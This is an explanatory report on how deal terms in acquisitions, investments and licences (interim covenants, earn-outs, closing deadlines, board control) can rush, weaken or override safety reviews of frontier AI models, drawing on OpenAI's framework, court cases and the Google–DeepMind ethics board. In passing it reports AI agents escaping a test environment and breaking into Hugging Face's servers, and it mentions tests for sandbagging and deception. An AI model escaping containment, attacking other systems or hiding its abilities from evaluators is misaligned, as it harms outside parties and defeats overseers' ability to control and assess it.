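# Deal terms that delay or override safety reviews of frontier AI models

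## Who decides that a model ships, and how company deals can change it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and only a few companies can afford to train one. Before releasing a new model to the public, its developer normally carries out a safety review, in which it tests the model for dangerous abilities and decides what the results mean for the release. Most large developers have also published a safety framework that describes which risks they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. These frameworks are company policy, written by the company's leaders, who can also change them. Who those leaders are depends on who owns the company.

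A business deal can affect a model's safety review even if the contract never mentions safety. When another company buys a developer, takes a large stake in it or licenses its models, the contract may reward an early launch or give release authority (the power to approve, delay or stop a release) to different people.

### From a trained model to a release

OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published the whole chain of decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests models for three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including their own improvement. For each ability it sets a "High" threshold, at which a model makes an existing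 route to severe harm significantly easier, and a "Critical" threshold, at which a model opens a new route. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical model.

OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, the testers use a version that rarely refuses requests. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

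If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could occur, the protection against it, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose what would be sufficient.

OpenAI specified, though, that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports and review decisions. An earlier set of guidelines also let the directors hold back a model that leadership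 had deemed safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). OpenAI released those guidelines after the board had briefly ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Two gaps in this procedure matter when a deal is involved. OpenAI set no minimum time for any of the steps, so a four-day review can comply. The framework also has no special protection against amendment. As with a release, the SAG gives its opinion on a proposed change and leadership decides. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, is slightly stricter about changes to its own text. Material changes go to the SSC "for oversight", and OpenAI undertakes to publish them within 30 days. It refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* on who approves a release.

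OpenAI's practice changed in 2026, but its public rulebook is still the April 2025 framework, since no replacement appears to have come out by late 2026. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing another version of the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, on cybersecurity. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

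According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs two safety reviews, one before it passes from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and another before it passes from there to outside customers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). A deal struck while a model is still in training could therefore affect a review many months before the model has a launch date.

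### Purchases, investments and licences

A purchase usually starts with a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding outline of the price and main conditions. This is probably the best time for anyone at the developer to ask for terms that protect its safety review, because the developer can still walk away easily. In a 2026 guide to AI deals, the law firm Katten advises the parties to discuss regulatory questions at this stage, because the answers shape the timetable and the promises that follow.

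The two companies first sign a binding contract, but ownership does not pass yet. If the deal needs approval, they wait for competition authorities to examine whether the combined company would have too much power over a market, and often for officials who screen foreign investment. Katten notes that in AI deals, competition authorities look beyond market shares to control of computing power, data, models, talent and distribution. The contract normally includes a long-stop date, after which a party may abandon the deal if approval has not come.

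Between signing and closing, the developer goes on training and releasing models. Its own managers still decide what to release, and merger law forbids the buyer to take control early. But the buyer has money at stake, so it asks for interim covenants, which are promises about how the developer will run its business until closing. Katten lists actions that a buyer would want to regulate during this period, including retraining models, releasing new AI features and altering safety guardrails. The firm recommends that the contract address such actions expressly and, where they matter, require the buyer's consent. This is sound advice for protecting the value of a purchase, but it also means that a developer that wants to tighten its guardrails before closing could need the buyer's permission.

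At closing, the buyer gets the shares and the power to choose the directors, who choose the chief executive. The buyer then moves data and computing onto its own systems, merges teams and puts the developer's models into its products. Under rules like OpenAI's, that last step could trigger a new review, because a significant change in deployment conditions can bring an existing model back within the framework's scope. The SAG decides doubtful cases. Part of the price may also depend on the developer meeting a target after closing. According to Katten, these payments, known as earn-outs, are common in AI deals, and the target is often a technical milestone or the delivery of a product.

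A minority investor buys only some of a company's shares and does not get to run it. It gains influence by negotiating for a board seat, a consent right (a contractual power to block a specified action), or a role supplying the computing power the developer depends on. Minority investments can be larger than most acquisitions. Katten cites $122 billion in committed capital that OpenAI secured in March 2026 and an Amazon investment of up to $25 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

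A licence lets another company run or sell a developer's model and does not require a transfer of shares. The developer keeps its staff and board, but two companies can now release the same model. If the developer's board stops the developer's launch, the terms of the licence determine whether the licensee must stop too.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company recruits a developer's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the developer. The developer survives, and its safety framework remains in force on paper. But the people who ran the safety tests may have left for the larger company, which has not taken over the promises the developer published.

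### What a deal can do to a review

A deal can affect a safety review in three ways, and they call for different remedies. The examples here are invented.

A deal deadline may cause a safety review to be postponed or rushed. For example, a buyer might owe the founders another $300 million if a model is on sale by 31 December. If the test team asks in November for six more weeks, agreeing could cost the founders that payment. The deadline creates this pressure without any change to the rules or the committee's membership. If the company's framework sets no minimum testing times, outsiders have no standard for judging whether the review was rushed.

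A deal may make a safety review's verdict advisory. For example, a developer's safety committee might be able to veto a release before an acquisition closes, but the purchase contract might require the buyer only to "consult" the committee afterwards. The same people may still run the same tests and write the same report, but the buyer can release the model whatever they conclude.

A deal may also replace the body that decides whether a model ships. For example, a buyer may dissolve the developer's board at closing and let its own product managers decide on launches. Outsiders can usually see this, because a change of directors is hard to hide. It is also the most thorough change, since the new body can shorten or ignore the tests.

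OpenAI's procedure shows why it is worth keeping these apart. A deal could not make the SAG's verdict advisory, because it is advisory already. The only body in that chain that can overrule the chief executive is the board, so the board is what a deal would have to weaken or replace. A buyer that gained the power to appoint OpenAI's directors would control the chief executive's job, the membership of the SAG and the text of the framework without amending a single sentence of it. (Whether anybody could gain that power over OpenAI depends on its unusual ownership.)

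Deals can also improve safety. A buyer may have a larger testing team than the developer or be more willing to wait for revenue, and a regulator whose approval the parties need can demand new protections.

To judge a particular deal, it helps to ask the same four things each time:

1. Who could stop a release before the deal?
2. Who could stop one after it?
3. Who could enforce the arrangement?
4. What happened when it was tested?

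A takeover often changes the formal rules about who decides to release a model less than headlines imply, because many safety committees never had a veto. Promises that look good tend to fail at enforcement. A buyer's promise to keep a safety committee is normally made to the sellers, who have been paid and may have no reason to sue.

Only a real disagreement, in which someone wanted to release a model and someone else wanted to wait, can test who decides. Such disagreements rarely become public, and they are hard to interpret when they do. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That is evidence that the company can delay its own releases, but it doesn't show whether the SAG, the chief executive or the board made the decision. We would need to know that to predict how well the arrangement would work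 under a new owner.

### What the public can know

Most of these contracts are unpublished. Private companies have no general duty to disclose a merger agreement or a licence, and the parties usually promise each other secrecy. No merger agreement in the known public record expressly postpones or waives a frontier developer's safety review, but so few agreements are public that this is weak evidence of how common such terms are. Much of the discussion is therefore about what a clause could do, and any claim about what a clause did needs a document or a witness to support it.

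The best evidence is a contract or internal email filed as a court exhibit, because it shows the actual wording. But lawyers choose which documents to file, judges let them redact passages, and a later amendment may have changed the terms. Testimony under oath better shows how an arrangement worked in practice and who thought they could make the final decision, but witnesses usually have an interest in the outcome and may be recalling events from years earlier.

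A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is much weaker than either. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office pleaded its facts "based on information and belief" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, meaning that the state believes them but has yet to prove them. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general. One allegation bears on how much outsiders can learn. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's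 *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If that is accurate, even a state with the power to compel documents has had trouble getting them.

Regulators' agreements are reliable where the signed text is public, and someone can enforce them. A regulator's own summary deserves more caution. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" when OpenAI restructured. In it, an official is describing the success of his own negotiation, and the quoted phrase doesn't specify who may halt which release.

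Only some companies, chiefly those that sell shares to the public, have to make securities filings, which are reports to investors. Companies tend to be careful about facts in these filings because a false statement can lead to liability. But they may summarise a contract instead of reproducing it, and they will mention a safety review only if management thinks investors would care.

Press reports are often the earliest source and sometimes the only one, but they are also the easiest to read too much into. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to an update that Constantin (2026) added to *OpenAI preparedness team* a day after first publishing it. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI reassigned staff but kept the team's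 name. Until a document or a named witness emerges, we can safely say only that the newspaper reported the change and the company denied it.

Outside evaluators may eventually provide better evidence of how reviews work in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can assess. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

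## Contract clauses that can postpone a safety review or move the release decision

The clauses most likely to affect a safety review are standard ones that lawyers developed for businesses unrelated to AI. The best-documented disputes over them concern hotels, oil wells, surgical robots and a video game. No court appears to have applied any of them to a frontier model yet, so we have to infer their effect on AI releases from how they worked in other industries.

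### Running the business until closing

An interim covenant usually combines a general promise to carry on as normal with a list of actions that need the buyer's consent. The chip maker AMD used this form in its August 2024 agreement to buy ZT Systems, which designs and makes data-centre servers. Until closing, ZT had to use commercially reasonable efforts to operate "in the ordinary course of business". It also needed AMD's written consent, which AMD could not unreasonably withhold or delay, for a long list of actions. These included starting a new line of business, exceeding its capital budget, hiring anyone at director level or above, and making material changes to its written policies on its use of open-source software.

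None of these terms concerns safety testing, but several could hinder a review if a frontier developer signed the same list. The developer might need consent to hire a new head of testing or buy extra computing power for the tests. ZT also promised not to do anything likely to release important trade secrets to outsiders, and a buyer could invoke a similar promise to oppose giving outside evaluators deep access to a model. If the open-source clause covered safety policies instead, the developer would have to ask the buyer before tightening its safety framework.

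Freezing the framework can also protect it, because the sellers then cannot loosen the rules to release a model before the sale closes. Whether the freeze helps or harms depends on how good the framework was at signing. AMD's contract made an exception for anything the law required. A developer that holds back a model under its own framework could not count on a similar exception, because it is normally following company policy rather than a legal requirement.

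Courts can read these promises strictly. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That Seller's Change of Business Operations* (2022) describes a $5.8 billion hotel sale in which the seller promised to operate "only in the ordinary course of business, consistent with past practice". When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the seller closed some hotels, cut services at others, and laid off or furloughed more than 5,000 people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the buyer abandon the purchase. *Supreme Court ─ Finding Seller's Responses to COVID-19 Violated Ordinary Course Covenant* (Reder and Embrey, 2022) points out that the seller's measures were reasonable and similar to others in the industry. The seller lost because it had not obtained the buyer's consent.

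That ruling creates a problem for a developer that discovers a serious danger during its sale. Pausing a large training run, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, may be sensible, but for most developers it would not be past practice. Under the hotel seller's wording, a developer that stopped training without asking the buyer might let the buyer abandon the deal, and in an emergency it would have little time to ask. AMD's wording was less strict, because ZT only had to make reasonable efforts and the general promise did not mention past practice. A developer that had often held models back would also be in a better position, since it could argue that doing so was its normal practice.

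For the same reason, a covenant based on past practice can protect a review. If a developer has tested every model for eight weeks, releasing the next one after two days would depart from past practice. But the developer makes this promise to the buyer, and a buyer that wanted the early launch could consent to it.

Computing contracts can make a safety pause more expensive. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) advises buyers to require that the developer keep meeting its minimum spending and usage commitments until closing. A developer that suspended a large training run would then have to find another use for the capacity or risk breaking its promise to the buyer. An exception for safety pauses would solve this, and the buyer might accept one if the developer kept paying the supplier.

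Some terms would add testing before closing. Reed Smith, a law firm, recommends that buyers of AI companies obtain a right to run their own adversarial tests, including tests for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities from evaluators. The parties would agree in advance on the consequences of a bad result, such as repairs on a fixed timetable, a lower price or cancellation. The sellers would also have to state that they had tested their systems and fixed or disclosed every material problem. A second group of testers with money at stake could find problems that the developer's team missed. But each finding may lower the price, so the sellers have a reason to keep the tests narrow. The repair timetable can also be too short for the fault that the testers find.

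### Consent over launches and spending

Besides a promise of business as usual, a buyer may ask the developer to obtain its consent before releasing any new model or spending more than a fixed sum. A veto over launches adds someone who can block an unsafe release, but the buyer could trade its consent for something else, such as a shorter review of a model it wants to sell after closing. A spending limit is probably the greater danger, because if it is low, the developer may need the buyer's approval for any expensive test.

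Merger law limits how much control a buyer can take before the competition authorities finish examining a deal. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to large deals to notify the authorities and wait while they examine the deal. Taking control during this wait is called gun-jumping. In January 2025 the US government brought and settled a gun-jumping case over the $1.445 billion purchase of EP Energy, an oil producer, by Verdun and its sister company XCL.

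According to the complaint in *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (Federal Register, 2025), from the day the parties signed, 26 July 2021, EP needed the buyers' approval for any operation likely to cost more than $250,000, which is less than 0.02% of the purchase price. The buyers had "sole discretion" over whether to approve. EP also had to ask before hiring field workers. XCL immediately stopped EP's work on new wells and let it resume about three weeks later, after the companies realised that the Federal Trade Commission would investigate the deal. EP then ran short of oil in September and October. XCL, which had agreed to bear the cost of any shortage, dealt directly with EP's customers, while Verdun told EP to raise some of its prices. The government counted 94 days of violation, ending when the parties amended the contract on 27 October.

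XCL and Verdun together agreed to pay $2,842,188.50, and EP agreed to pay the same amount. The companies did not admit wrongdoing. Gibson Dunn (2025) called the total a record and noted that Legends Hospitality had settled a gun-jumping case for $3.5 million a few months earlier. The three oil companies also accepted ten years of compliance duties, including annual training and an antitrust compliance officer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty From 2021 Deal*. The penalty was only about 0.4% of the purchase price, which a buyer in a hurry might consider an acceptable cost.

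Frontier developers release models several times a year, so a release is arguably ordinary business for them, as drilling a well was for EP. Before the deal closes, a buyer would run a similar legal risk if it chose which models the developer could release, or told the developer to skip a test or run a longer one. Ordering a longer test is also risky because the law protects the developer's independence whether the developer would test more or less. The developer's managers also have a reason to resist, since EP paid half of the penalty for letting its buyers take over.

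A developer could not rely on this protection to save a safety review in time, because the government acted more than three years after the events and was concerned with competition. The waiting period can also end before the deal closes. Merger law also allows many consent rights. The government objected partly because EP's contract made no exception for ordinary business, which implies that a buyer has more freedom to require consent for unusual steps. The hotel case suggests that an emergency halt to training could count as unusual, in which case a buyer might lawfully require its approval for the halt even though it could not do so for a routine launch.

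### The final date for closing

The long-stop date for the ZT purchase was 17 August 2025, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2024). Two automatic extensions could move it to 17 February 2026 if certain regulatory approvals were still missing. AMD would have owed ZT $300 million if the deal had failed for lack of those approvals.

If a buyer will not close and pay until the developer completes a safety review of its newest model, the final date for closing puts pressure on that review. AMD's automatic extensions were available only if every other condition had been met or waived, or was ready to be met. Under the same terms, a review still running on 17 August would block the extension, and either party could then walk away. The developer would also lose the $300 million fee, which was payable only if the regulatory conditions were the sole obstacle. It would therefore have a strong reason to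 declare the review complete in early August. The remedy is to add an unfinished safety review to the events that extend the date and preserve the fee.

A late closing deadline may help the safety review if closing does not depend on that review. The developer's managers keep their authority over releases until closing, so a long wait for regulatory approval gives them time to finish the tests under their existing rules.

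### Earn-outs: reasons to hurry and reasons to delay

The interim covenants lapse at closing, and the buyer takes control. The sellers' main remaining interest is often the earn-out, a further payment that depends on what happens after closing. A typical clause specifies the amount, the event that triggers payment and a deadline, and the buyer usually promises some level of effort to bring the event about. An earn-out lets the parties agree on a price when they disagree about the company's prospects. AMD, for example, agreed to pay up to $300 million in cash and $100 million in shares if certain conditions were met after it closed the ZT purchase.

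If an earn-out depends on releasing a model by a deadline, the sellers want the release to happen in time, even if that means less testing. The buyer keeps the money if the release is late, so it may prefer to wait if the delay would cost it less in lost sales than the earn-out. Such a buyer might find a long safety review convenient, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being careful or saving money.

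In the leading recent case, a buyer did too little to reach agreed milestones. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in April 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. Up to $2.35 billion more depended on later milestones, chiefly clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). J&J promised to pursue these milestones as it usually would for a "priority" device of similar potential. It reached none of them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026), and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of the former shareholders. In 2024 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that J&J had broken its promise "almost immediately", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *J&J's Earnout Appeal Turns on Gaps in $3 Billion Robot Deal* (2025). She also found that J&J had committed fraud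 to win the deal and awarded the sellers more than $1 billion.

J&J appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). Because J&J had promised to treat the robot as a priority, it could not neglect the milestones whenever profits or competition made something else more attractive. The court also upheld the finding of fraud, which rested on a false statement by J&J's chief executive.

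J&J won on one point. The contract tied the first milestone to the FDA clearance for devices substantially equivalent to ones already on sale. The FDA then closed that route for the robot's first use and required a more demanding review. The trial judge had held that an implied duty of good faith obliged J&J to pursue the milestone by the new route. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the parties could have foreseen the change and the contract had placed that risk on the sellers. Judges apply the implied duty only to developments the parties could not have anticipated, and will not use it to add protections that "easily could have been drafted" during the negotiations. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues) attributes $300 million of the original award to this milestone. The final judgment was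 about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers.

The decision matters for AI because developers also change their safety reviews. An earn-out might depend on a release "approved under the developer's 2025 safety framework". If the developer later adds a second review, as OpenAI did in 2026, the sellers will probably bear the delay unless the contract provides for it. They may therefore press the company to keep the older, quicker procedure. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) reports a law firm's advice to plan for a regulator that eliminates, replaces or modifies the required approval. The same advice suits a company's internal approvals.

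J&J's promise of effort, which the contract measured against the company's usual practice for important products, also suggests wording that would protect a review. Under similar wording, a buyer that always tests its important models thoroughly could argue that a full review is part of the effort it promised. That would be harder to argue if the buyer had promised to launch "as soon as possible".

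In another Delaware case, which is closer to a model release, the buyer took over the launch decision. The South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus an earn-out of up to $250 million that depended on revenue through 31 December 2025 (*Delaware Chancery Orders Equitable Extension of Earnout Window*, 2026). While the studio was preparing an early version of its game *Subnautica 2*, Krafton dismissed three senior people and took control of the studio. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, describes this as an attempt to escape the earn-out. In March 2026 the Court of Chancery found that Krafton had breached the purchase contract. It restored the studio's chief executive, Edward Gill, with "full operational authority" and said he could proceed with the release, according to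 Bloomberg Law's *Krafton Must Return Control to Subnautica 2 Studio's CEO* (2026).

Leaving operational control with the sellers is a reasonable way to stop a buyer from cheating them when the product is a video game. With a frontier model, the same right could let founders with a large payment at stake launch over the owner's objections. A buyer that sincerely thought the model dangerous would need a term allowing it to intervene. Sellers who negotiate for operational control should therefore expect a careful buyer to ask for a safety exception, and will want to know who decides when it applies.

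Troutman Pepper's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026) reports that the court also extended the earn-out period by 258 days to make up for Gill's wrongful removal. That moved the deadline to 15 September 2026, and the sellers kept a right to extend it to 15 March 2027, according to Wccftech. But the extension was a remedy for Krafton's breach. If a model misses its deadline because testers found a real fault, nobody has broken the contract, and the Auris appeal suggests that a court would not add the time, so the sellers would have to negotiate an extension before signing.

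### What a six-week review can cost the sellers

An invented example shows how much such an extension can be worth. Suppose the sellers receive $400 million only if a model is released by 31 December. A safety review runs from 1 November to 13 December. There is a 70% chance that the testers find nothing serious and the model ships 18 days before the deadline. There is a 30% chance that they find a fault that takes six more weeks to fix, in which case the model ships on 24 January and the sellers lose the whole payment.

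The review therefore costs the sellers an expected 0.3 × $400 million = $120 million. Now suppose the contract extends the deadline by the length of any safety hold (the extra time needed to fix a fault). A six-week hold moves the deadline from 31 December to 11 February, so the sellers still receive the payment if the model is released on 24 January.

| Arrangement | Payment if there is no fault (70%) | Payment if there is a fault (30%) | Expected payment |
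|---|---|---|---|
| Release on 1 November without a review | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Review with a fixed deadline | $400 million | $0 | $280 million |
| Review with an extended deadline | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |

The calculation leaves out interest on the later payment and any harm an untested model might do. It also assumes that the repair works and takes exactly six weeks.

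With a fixed deadline, the sellers gain from a less thorough review as well as from a shorter one. If weaker tests cut the chance of finding the fault from 30% to 10%, the sellers' expected payment rises by $80 million, although the model is no safer. The sellers lose nothing if a repair takes 18 days but $400 million if it takes 19, so an engineer who estimates three weeks will probably face pressure from the founders. Starting the review by 8 October would avoid the problem by leaving time for both the tests and the repair, but the model may not be ready by then.

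The extension also reduces the buyer's incentive to prolong the review. Under the fixed deadline, a buyer that controlled the review could save $400 million by prolonging it past the end of December. If the deadline moves with the hold, prolonging the review only delays the payment.

Sellers could abuse the clause by calling an ordinary engineering delay a safety hold and collecting the payment anyway. The buyer could abuse it by refusing to classify a real safety delay as a hold or by keeping the hold in place indefinitely. The contract needs to specify who can declare a hold, what evidence they need and when the hold ends. Whoever declares a hold should have no share in the earn-out and should not report to the executives who would have to pay it. A cap on the total extension would limit false claims, but if it is too short, a real safety delay could still make the sellers lose their payment.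 In this example, the cap would have to be at least 24 days for the sellers to be paid after a six-week repair.

Other payment terms can offset the pressure to hurry. Reed Smith recommends that buyers set aside part of the price for 18 to 24 months to cover AI-related claims, and that they consider reducing earn-outs if defined regulatory outcomes do not occur. Sellers who could lose money over a faulty release would have a reason to want it tested. But the terms would have to cover releases after closing, and the firm's suggested protection against AI-caused harm concerns what the developer did before closing.

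### Delivery duties

A delivery duty requires the developer to supply a model by a certain date, often to a customer or licensee. Late delivery may lead to damages or let the customer cancel. Unlike a missed earn-out, which hurts only the sellers, a missed delivery hurts the company, so the buyer and the sellers may both want to shorten the review.

If a contract requires the developer to hand over a model as soon as training ends, the customer may receive it before the safety review is complete. The same risk arises with licences such as Microsoft's for OpenAI's models. If the contract instead defines the product as a model that has passed the review, the developer doesn't have to deliver anything until then. The customer would reasonably want some protection in return, such as a right to cancel after a long delay.

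Computing suppliers may also obtain delivery promises. Mayer Brown notes that many computing contracts require the supplier's consent when the customer is sold, and that a supplier with sole discretion may demand concessions in return. A cloud company that sells access to AI models could ask the developer to deliver its next model by a fixed date. Mayer Brown advises buyers to reserve the right to approve any concession that would bind the business after closing. A buyer with that right could reject an unsafe date, but it might just as easily accept the date for the extra sales.

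Under an unusual term in the EP Energy contract, if the buyers refused to approve an operation, they were liable for any commitments EP missed as a result. The government treated this term as further evidence of gun-jumping, so it is a poor model for the period before a deal closes. But in an ordinary supply contract, a customer could accept part of the same risk by agreeing not to claim damages for delays caused by a genuine safety hold.

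### Directors and the safety framework

A contract can transfer authority over model releases without mentioning releases if it lets the buyer appoint directors. In a full purchase, the old directors commonly resign at closing and the buyer's nominees replace them, taking over any power the old board had to stop a release. AMD's contract with ZT, for example, has a section on director resignations.

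A minority investor usually gets less control. One seat on a board of nine lets it receive information and take part in discussions, but it cannot order a launch alone. A right to remove the chief executive, or to approve a new one, would matter much more under rules like OpenAI's, which let the chief executive decide on releases. Such rights can protect a review if they belong to someone who does not profit from an early release. For instance, the deal could bar the buyer from removing the head of safety testing without an independent director's consent.

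Krafton's court defeat suggests that a contract can restrain a buyer's board after closing. The court declared a board resolution of 1 July 2025 ineffective "to the extent it infringes on Gill's operational control right", as Kotaku quotes the order. The resolution had blocked the game's release, according to Wccftech. But a safety team that lost its veto after a takeover would probably not have the specific contractual right, the representative who could sue or the up to $250 million at stake that the studio's sellers had.

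The buyer rarely needs a special clause to rewrite the safety framework, because control of the company includes control of its policies. Lawyers often treat the change as routine good practice. Reed Smith's *AI deals, no illusions* advises buyers to extend their AI governance standards to the acquired company and to test security within 60 to 90 days of closing. In its other guide, Reed Smith recommends a committee of legal, security, product and safety representatives to approve models. It also recommends scheduling adversarial tests and requiring staff to escalate problems.

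Having safety staff share the release decision with the people responsible for selling the product would probably be an improvement at a small AI company with no formal testing. At a frontier developer whose safety team could previously stop a launch, it might reduce that team's authority. The result would depend on whether the safety representative had a veto or only one vote among several.

If a model is still under safety review when the deal closes, the buyer could restart the review under its own rules, which might delay the release past an earn-out deadline, or end the review early under looser rules. The parties can prevent both by agreeing that any review already under way will finish with the same rules and decision-makers it began with.

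## Google and DeepMind: an ethics board as a condition of sale

Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 is an early example of an AI developer's founders negotiating over safety as well as price. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. They were still far from that goal when they sold, so any safety promise concerned technology that nobody had built. DeepMind had mostly used its software for e-commerce and games, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*.

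Hassabis had other potential buyers, which gave him some bargaining power. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him at length for the book *The Infinity Machine*, described the bidding at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch. Google was keen to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis had dinner with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg mainly to hurry Google along. Elon Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computing power.

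Reports differ on the price Google paid for DeepMind. Popular Science put it at around $500 million, while Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, gave $600 million. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* gave £400 million, as did Mallaby, who converted it to $658 million. Some reporters may have counted deferred payments to the founders that others left out, but that is a guess.

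### What Google promised

The companies did not confirm an ethics board when they announced the sale. The public learned of the board from a leak to the technology news site The Information, which published *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) on 26 January. Popular Science wrote that it was unclear who would sit on the board or when Google would have to consult it.

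Accounts of the board's job differ. A news report from the week of the sale, *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots*, described a joint Google and DeepMind board that would set rules for Google's use of the technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later told The Guardian that Google had promised a "neutral" board to "oversee and consult" DeepMind's future operations. If the board's role was only to consult, it could not have forbidden a release.

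Tallinn, who had not taken part in the negotiations, also said that Google's offer was not the best one financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of this promise. If he was right, the founders gave up money to get the board, and they probably wanted it for more than publicity.

In January 2016, two years after the sale, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about the board. He replied that DeepMind had convened it, that it was internal and confidential, and that its purpose for the moment was "to educate the people on that board". A spokesperson later explained that DeepMind wanted independent experts from outside AI, who needed time to catch up. The company refused to name the members or say what they discussed.

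The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the slow start, telling The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term questions, so setting it up well mattered more than setting it up quickly. This was a fair point when DeepMind's most famous system played the board game Go. But because of the secrecy, outsiders would be unable to tell whether the board was ready when DeepMind built something more dangerous.

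### The reported agreement on general intelligence

Hodson gives the most detailed account of the board's powers. A person familiar with the sale told him that Google and DeepMind had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, and that senior London barristers had drafted it. The agreement reportedly put DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", under the control of an Ethics Board. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping control of the technology. Another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board.

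Neither company has published the agreement, so this account still relies on anonymous sources. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of whom were not authorised to talk about DeepMind. Hassabis declined to be interviewed. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

Even if the account is accurate, it leaves out the terms that would determine how strong the agreement was. We don't know how the contract defined AGI or who would declare that DeepMind had built it. If Google could dispute the declaration, it could keep the technology out of the board's control for as long as the dispute lasted. We also don't know how many other members the board had, so we can't tell whether the founders could have outvoted Google's nominees. Because the reported agreement covered only AGI, it would not have given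 the board a say in the release of an ordinary model.

Enforcement would have been harder still. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties, then at closing Google became the sole owner of the company it had made the promise to. Google could now choose DeepMind's directors, so DeepMind could hardly have taken Google to court without Google's permission. The founders could have avoided this by signing in their own names or by giving an outside trustee the right to sue, but Hodson did not report that they did either. (The independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, has sued its corporate owner.)

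### The health business and the independence talks

DeepMind's health business gave an early sign of how far the founders' promises would bind Google. In February 2016 DeepMind created a health division under Suleyman. Its main product was Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Since the work required patient records, Suleyman set up a separate Independent Review Panel. It was much more open than the Ethics Board. DeepMind made the members' names public, including that of the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and The Guardian reported that they would be unpaid and free to criticise the company in public.

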